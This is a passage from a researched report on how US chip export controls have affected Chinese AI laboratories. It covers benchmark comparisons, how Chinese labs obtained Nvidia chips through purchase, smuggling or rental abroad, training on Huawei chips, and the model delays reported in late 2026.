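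| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
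| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Overall rating** | All five fields | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and trailed it by 14 to 17 points in hacking, software translation and abstract puzzles.

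To get the overall rating, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty, and it picks the values that best fit all the results. It then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that on a task V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

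CAISI's rating put V4 near GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, CAISI found V4 about level with models two months old. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The rating also depends on CAISI weighting each field equally. The single hacking test and the single puzzle test, two of V4's worst, therefore make up two-fifths of the result, while the three mathematics tests together make up one-fifth.

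CAISI's newest evaluation of a Kimi model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

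In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the best two models. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the public versions would probably have refused some of this work.

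### Late 2026

Raschka's 93 days is the most recent general estimate, and it is much shorter than the estimates for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for hacking, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, about four months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and five before it published the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

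Barry and Raschka both compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only approximates comparing China with the United States. Some good Chinese models are closed, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to customers before releasing its weights, so counting from the release of the weights makes China look slightly slower than it was.

### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train for public tests. They may leave test questions in the training text by accident, or practise heavily on similar problems, which gives a model real skill that doesn't carry over to other work. This would explain why V4 looks two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and eight on CAISI's. In 2026 CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which no developer could have trained on. Nathan Lambert, as quoted by 4o4-ai, considers Chinese and other open laboratories very good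 at keeping up on established tests, but in his experience closed models are "more robust and generally useful" at the same score. American developers practise on public tests too, so this distorts the gap only to the extent that Chinese developers do it more.

Scores also depend on how many tokens each model uses on a task. DeepSeek credits V4's reasoning results partly to longer reasoning. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than the American models used. His best guess was a lag of six months, compared with 95 days on Raschka's index. But a comparison at equal cost could favour the Chinese models, because their tokens are cheap. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4 cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper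 to 41% more expensive. As with R1, though, a low price is weak evidence of how much compute a model needs.

The gap also differs by type of work. All the models in CAISI's table score above 90% in mathematics, and a difference of two or three problems can reverse their order. Longer tasks separate them better, because an agent may never recover from a small early mistake. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

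All these figures leave out models that American companies keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. It was the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that the delay gave those defenders a head start before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities. In November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, so the bias depends on who waits longer. If an American company kept a model private for five months and a Chinese company kept its equivalent private for one, a public gap of three months would mean a real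 gap of seven.

### What a steady gap says about the controls

Nobody has observed what the gap would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's index cannot supply a comparison from before they began, because its data start in January 2023, three months after the first rules. These invented figures show how different effects could leave the same gap of seven months:

| Assumption | Gap without controls | Observed gap | Effect of controls |
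|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips were the main thing holding China back | 1 month | 7 months | 6 months of delay |
| The gap is the time it takes to copy a leader | 7 months | 7 months | None |
| Scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient | 9 months | 7 months | 2 months gained |

McGuire argues that the controls helped preserve a seven-month lead, which assumes something like the first row, while the Brookings commentary assumes something like the last row. The gap alone is not enough to tell which assumption is right.

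It does count against some bolder predictions. In *Prediction*, a company blog post from mid-2026, Jamie Dborin extended the trend in one index and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Nearly two years after R1, efficient training had not brought Chinese laboratories level with American ones. Amodei had predicted that laboratories short of chips would fall far behind the leaders, but that had not happened either. Lambert found it "surprising" that the closed models' margin had not grown, given how much more compute their developers have.

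Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the difference in chips would suggest. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Lin and Heim estimate, a sevenfold shortage should put China almost two years behind, but the measured gap is well under half of that. Distillation and published methods probably account for part of the difference. National totals also exaggerate the disadvantage of any one Chinese laboratory, because several competing American developers share the US total and use some of it to serve hundreds of millions of users.

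Laboratories with plenty of chips can also trail far behind. Amazon can buy whatever Nvidia will sell it, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into its model than Moonshot did, but the comparison shows that a laboratory's lag can depend heavily on things other than export rules.

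Chinese laboratories could stay the same number of months behind American ones while the gap in ability more than doubled, because reasoning models improve faster than models without reasoning training. On Epoch AI's index, models without that training gained about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, so the same lag equals about 8.

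## How Chinese laboratories obtained computing power under the controls

Chinese laboratories have trained most of their best models on American chips. They bought some before a ban, bought others in versions that the rules still allowed, rented more in other countries and, according to American officials, also used smuggled ones. A laboratory's success reflects where Washington set the limits if it used permitted chips, and how well Washington enforced them if it used smuggled ones.

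### What the rules measured

The rules rate a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = T × b,

where T is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's specifications give these approximate figures:

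| Chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips (GB a second) | Memory speed (GB a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted in October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Restricted in April 2025, later licensed |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Open to licensing since January 2026 |
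| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Not allowed |

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds: a TPP of 4,800 and links that carried 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing its calculation speed. Chinese companies could therefore continue for another year to buy a chip that calculated as fast as the H100.

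In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed link speed from its criteria for restricting chips, which brought the H800 under the rule. It also restricted some slower chips that had high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is about half the main limit. The new rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore good for running models despite being poor for training them, so the 2023 rule restricted the development of Chinese models more than their use.

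The US government closed that opening in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, then began granting licences in August. In December President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. A rule put this into effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such applications, but they now consider them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds them.

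The exporter's shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and its sales to China may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must check who uses the chips, including over the internet, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

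These conditions held up sales at first, and a Reuters story in Arab News described shipments as stalled in February 2026. Sales later grew, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in a single quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, nearly 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

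Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, announced the end of the company's H200 sales to China on 17 November. Harvey Jones, who chairs Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The largest legal supply of advanced chips to China in 2026 therefore lasted only a few months, and it arrived too late to explain the models that Chinese laboratories released in the first half of the year.

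### Chips that DeepSeek bought legally

DeepSeek already had 10,000 A100s when the controls began, and the October 2022 rule still allowed it to buy H800s. It reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3 and 512 for R1's reasoning training.

R1 is therefore weak evidence about what a strict control would do. DeepSeek built a model close to o1 with 2,048 H800s, but that does not show it could have done so without them. If the 2023 limits had applied from the start, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of those chips. A well-funded company might have managed that, at a much higher cost and with more difficulty making the chips work together.

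In written testimony to a House committee, Allen addressed two common claims about DeepSeek. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that a company can develop and serve good models without large numbers of leading chips. The history of the H800 fits both judgements, because a control can fail if its limit is badly chosen, even if chips matter a great deal.

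DeepSeek says it bought its chips legally, but some reports suggest it also obtained restricted ones. According to Asia Times, three unnamed sources told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though its stock of high-end Nvidia chips was far below the 50,000 that some people had claimed. American authorities have investigated whether it bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Neither report shows that DeepSeek used such chips for V3 or R1. The number of GPU-hours it reported for V3 is plausible for H800s, but it would be about as plausible for H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed.

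### The smuggling allegations

The evidence of illegal supply is stronger for DeepSeek's next generation of models. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged method: data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell the chips installed them and passed an inspection by the server makers, then workers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the report's figure as 2,000 to 2,300 chips.

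Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no proof of "phantom datacenters" and called the idea "far-fetched". But smugglers had already brought large numbers of smaller chips into China. PhoneArena notes that the US Justice Department had recently broken up an operation that had smuggled more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as V3 required. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate a year later that he believed smuggling was happening.

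In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model, V4, on Blackwell chips that were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, but predicted that the company would remove signs of the chips from the model.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. PhoneArena had reported in December that the company denied using Blackwell and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C, but PhoneArena did not say where DeepSeek made this statement. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it did not name the training chips in the technical report, as McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations article. It had named them in the report on V3. The omission is consistent with smuggling, but a company under political pressure to use Chinese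 chips might also prefer not to mention American chips it had rented legally.

Technical evidence followed in November. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis by Will DePue, examined the weights that Chinese laboratories had published. Before training, software fills a network with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on chips with different core counts. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for the ones that best matched each model's traces.

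| Laboratory | Latest model that matches the older Hopper generation | First model that matches Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4 (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The matches are too strong to be chance. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest matches for the Blackwell models were between 49 and 1,385 above it. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used, including one by Nvidia.

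The analysis has two limits. A match identifies only the chip that created a model's starting weights, and the laboratory could have moved the training to other chips afterwards. Moving a whole training run this way would be odd, so much of the training probably ran on Blackwell chips too. The more serious limit is that the weights do not show where the chips were. A Chinese laboratory could have used Blackwell chips in Malaysia without smuggling anything, so DePue does not conclude that anyone broke export law.

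The method contradicts DeepSeek's reported denial that it used any Blackwell chips. DePue also estimated from the model's size and training data that V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. That is close to the number in The Information's report, but his estimate has a wide margin of error, from 750 to 6,000 chips. The claim that the chips were in China still rests on unnamed officials and sources.

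Several good laboratories seem not to have used Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200. The method cannot distinguish between these three chips, so it cannot show whether the laboratories bought theirs legally. But the results suggest that laboratories did not need Blackwell to stay within several months of American models.

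### Computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use chips it was not allowed to import by renting them in another country. The controls covered shipments of chips, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought Nvidia's chips could let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but those companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others.

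DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Malaysian site was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The number of chips is more than ten times his best estimate for V4-Pro. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

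Moonshot seems to have both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The US government said so in July, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. By this account, the company got around Chinese import restrictions as well as American export controls. DePue's match of Kimi K3 to Blackwell supports the claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but cannot show how many it bought and how many it rented.

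The US government had tried to deal with overseas chips once before. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and several allies objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and its replacement took 18 months.

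The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit covers the total at one site or at several sites that operate as a single system. A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

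The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying American companies are exempt. This licence requirement targets smuggling, while the part of the rule on data centres targets the legal rental of computing power.

Twelve million TPP is equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. These calculations show how the limit compares with known training runs:

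| Training run | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| R1's reasoning training | 512 H800s | 8 million | 0.7 |
| V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| V4-Pro (DePue's estimate) | 2,000–2,500 Blackwell chips | 72–90 million | 6–7.5 |
| ByteDance's site in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell chips | 1,300 million | 108 |

A Chinese laboratory could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to repeat R1's reasoning training, but pre-training a model like V3 would exceed the limit. The limit makes sense if the aim is to restrict new base models. However, anyone who already has a strong base model can do useful work below the limit, and Chinese laboratories publish such models openly.

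A laboratory might also divide its work among several small data centres that do not count as linked. Reinforcement learning suits this better than pre-training because separate sites can generate trial answers without constantly exchanging data. The government will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the definition of linked sites to be a main subject. Moonshot would expect longer gaps between its major releases if it lost all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

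### Running and training models on Huawei's chips

Chinese chips are the only source of computing power that American officials cannot cut off by refusing a licence, although officials can limit the equipment used to make the chips. Reports about DeepSeek's V4 often confused two uses of these chips, and the difference matters for the controls.

It is well established that V4 can run on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said at the model's release that it had adapted V4 for inference on Huawei's Ascend platform, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Huawei made the same claim for its whole line of large Ascend systems, the South China Morning Post reported.

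The claims about training are much less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* stated that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. According to Baptista of Reuters, Huawei said only that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside the companies knew how large that part was. DePue found that both versions of V4 had started training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rules out the account in Tom's Hardware but is compatible with Huawei's.

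DeepSeek apparently tried to move its training software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese news site 36Kr, who attributes V4's late arrival partly to this move. Zhou also reports a serious training failure in mid-2025.

A technical report from July 2026 gives the best public evidence on what Ascend chips can do. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of V4 on Huawei's Ascend 910C. The team measured its efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation:

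Utilisation = useful arithmetic done per second / maximum arithmetic the chips can do per second.

Utilisation counts only the arithmetic that the model's design requires, so time spent waiting, moving data or repeating calculations lowers it. With publicly available software, the team trained V4-Pro at 11.67% utilisation. A long series of improvements raised this to 34.22%, so the same chips did 2.93 times as much training in a day.

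The reasons for the low starting figure show how difficult it is to change chips. Communication between processors took up 52% of the recorded working time. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to divide the model among many of them, which then had to exchange results constantly. V4's sparse attention was another bottleneck. The slowest single operation was calculating how to adjust the weights in this part of the network, because the processors' arithmetic units were mostly idle while they waited for scattered pieces of data.

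That step occurs only in training, which is one reason a chip can run a model well but still be awkward for training it. The team moved some data to ordinary computer memory, divided the model differently and used an AI agent to rewrite slow pieces of software. Engineers must redo much of this work when a model's design changes.

A utilisation of 34% is respectable for such a complicated model. It cannot be compared directly with the 23% that Epoch AI calculated for V3, because Epoch AI used the H800's faster 8-bit arithmetic as the maximum. Utilisation also does not measure absolute speed. By the manufacturers' figures, a B200 does roughly three times as much arithmetic per second as a 910C, so at equal utilisation a laboratory would need about three 910Cs to replace one B200.

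*SLAI T-Rex* also covers only the later and smaller stages of training. The team started from V4's published weights, trained the model further on text about planning and scheduling problems, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on such problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. One run with V4-Flash used 128 Ascend processors for 800 steps without a failure, which is good evidence of stability on a small scale. But the team did no reinforcement learning or pre-training from scratch, so its report does not show that Huawei's chips could have produced V4.

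In April, the South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, and McGuire called DeepSeek "extraordinarily dependent on U.S. technology". The July report weakens that judgement for post-training, but not for pre-training. The best counterexample is LongCat-2.0, a model that the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips other than GPUs. Meituan did not name the chips' maker, but DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights, so the company may have trained the model without Nvidia chips.

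### How much computing power China has

Even good Chinese chips help only if Huawei can make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The number for 2026 is uncertain because Kessler, who defends export controls, has some reason to give a low figure, and Huawei may not meet its plan.

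Both figures are small beside what Chinese companies could get from Nvidia. In raw computing power, ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would equal about 108,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, more than half of Kessler's maximum for a year. This helps explain why Chinese laboratories rented or smuggled American chips. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of domestic chips.

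Manufacturing is the main limit on Huawei. The Chinese company SMIC makes the Ascend 910C with an older process than the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's H200, and SMIC cannot buy the advanced machines it would need to catch up. Memory is a second limit. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which few companies can make, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Even if Huawei made more processors, it might not have enough memory to finish them all. DeepSeek said in April that the price of V4-Pro could fall once Huawei increased production of its newer Ascend 950, which suggests that chip supply was already limiting DeepSeek's service.

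The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section. If that estimate counts chips by location, it leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. But even if they had rented every chip outside both countries, China's share would have been about 28%, and the United States would still have had more than two and a half times as much.

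## What the shortage of computing power has cost Chinese laboratories

A laboratory without enough chips has some choice among running fewer experiments, releasing its models later and serving fewer users. Suppose it has 9,000 chips and uses a third of them for experiments, a third to train its next model in four months, and a third to serve 3 million users. If it loses 1,500 chips, it can halve its experiments, take eight months to train the model, or turn away half its users. A severe shortage can therefore have no visible effect on release dates, for example. Chinese companies have admitted to trouble serving users and training models on time, but they disclose very little about their experiments.

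### Serving users

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Baptista reported that, according to the company, Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much of the service it could offer. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 with Pro and $0.28 with Flash. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek expected problems with throughput, the number of tokens it could produce in a given time, until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

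After the United States restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, the resulting shortage reportedly made it harder for other companies to offer DeepSeek's R1, which many of them ran on the H20 (TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025)).

DeepSeek's admission is good evidence that a lack of chips restricted the use of its best model, because few companies want to tell customers that they cannot serve them. The price difference is weaker evidence, because Pro is a much larger model and would cost more to run even if chips were plentiful. On 24 May DeepSeek permanently cut Pro's price by 75%, according to *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a post on a Google developer forum. The post attributes the cut to Huawei's new systems, but DeepSeek had not expected many of those before July. Either the company found capacity sooner than it had predicted, or the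 shortage had affected the original price less than the company had suggested.

American companies were also short of chips. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use to cope with demand, and that other Chinese developers had raised prices and ended unlimited subscriptions. Limits on V4 therefore do not prove that the export controls worked. But American companies could order more of Nvidia's best chips, while DeepSeek was waiting for Huawei.

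### The fifteen months between R1 and V4

DeepSeek released several updates after R1, including V3.2, but took 15 months to produce its next major model. Reporters had expected a successor called R2 in 2025, but The Information reported that June that the H20 shortage had delayed it. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance, so the company might have held the model back even with enough chips. In its summary of the report, TechNode also wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, which conflicts with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported for V3 and the 512 for R1's reasoning training.

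In August 2025 the Financial Times gave another explanation. It reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1, but the team could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and labelling the training data also took longer than planned. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV later also linked V4's delay to Huawei's chips, but presented the delay as part of a strategic shift to domestic technology (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*).

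It is debatable how much of this delay to blame on American controls, because Beijing was also discouraging the use of American chips. Days before the Financial Times report, it had warned Chinese companies against buying the H20, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) notes. The controls gave Beijing a strong reason to want domestic chips, but it might have pushed companies to use them even without the controls.

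Some of the other explanations have little to do with chips. 36Kr's reporting, translated by ChinaTalk, mentions changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. At least five core researchers and engineers had left since mid-2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*, a blog post about the technical report, attributes the long training to the model's size and to instability in its mixture-of-experts layers. A laboratory with plenty of chips could have had all these problems, although it could have tested more solutions at once.

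A shortage of suitable chips probably contributed to the delay, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many of the 15 months it accounts for. DePue estimates that the final training of V4-Pro took two to three months, so most of the time went to other work, including failed runs and experiments.

### Experiments

How laboratories divide their computing power is the best clue to how much they experiment. Denain and Wu roughly estimate that Z.ai and MiniMax had less computing power than OpenAI and used a smaller share of it for anything other than final training runs.

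The shortage of computing power has plausibly reduced the number of experiments Chinese laboratories run, but there is no good direct evidence of this. Laboratories that follow others also need fewer experiments, so a low number would not show that scarcity was the cause.

### The delays of November 2026

New evidence appeared in November 2026, within days of the American rule on overseas data centres. Two accounts come from a Reuters report of 26 November, published by The Business Times. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes two more, from companies' calls with investors.

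| Company | Reported effect | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two unnamed people |
| Z.ai | The release could slip from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | One unnamed person (forecast) |
| Moonshot | The interval between major models could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | Unnamed people (forecast) |
| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model will take longer to train | Martin Lau, Tencent's president |
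| Alibaba | Growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% a year to between 30% and 45% | Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive (forecast) |

Only Z.ai's missed release had already happened, and the new rule probably did not cause it. Z.ai was still training GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, when the rule took effect on 19 November. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had become more effective. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributes the delay to the latest chip restrictions, which goes further than Reuters' sources did. The delay is better evidence that Z.ai depended on American models' answers than that it ran out of chips.

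The forecast of a longer interval for Moonshot assumes it loses all its overseas computing, but the rule allows smaller amounts of rented computing and lets suppliers apply for licences. A slowdown is still plausible. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, and it forecasts Kimi K4 only for mid-2027 if the interval doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been blocking Moonshot from distilling their models, and it has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Kimi K4 is late, it will be hard to tell whether the lost computing or the lost access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mattered more.

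Tencent gives the clearest evidence that the rule itself is slowing training. In 2026 the company had released a major version of Hunyuan every two months on average, according to ifeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). Lau told investors on 18 November that Tencent's rented and self-built computing power were both constrained, so the next version would probably take longer (TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)). "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Tencent also ended some prepaid contracts for computing power, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the call. Lau is more credible than an unnamed source because he spoke on the record and had to disappoint investors. But he did not say how long the delay would be, and American restrictions are also a convenient excuse for a late model.

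Tencent's customers, by contrast, had not noticed a shortage. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that the cloud business mainly runs existing models and can do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Cloud revenue growth had risen from 21% to 35% in a quarter, and WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work, had more than 10 million daily users. Ball and others would predict the opposite, since they expect controls to restrict the use of AI more than the development of models. Chinese chips become good enough to run models long before they are good enough to train them, so they replace Nvidia's chips first in serving users. American controls therefore mainly slow down training for a company that has enough Chinese chips.

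Alibaba expects to serve fewer customers than it could have with more chips. Its AI and cloud unit had revenue of 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Another year of 53% growth would raise quarterly revenue to 93 billion yuan. Growth of 30% to 45% would raise it to between 79 billion and 88 billion, which is $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion less per quarter. Wu expects growth to return to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026).

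### Forecasts of a wider gap

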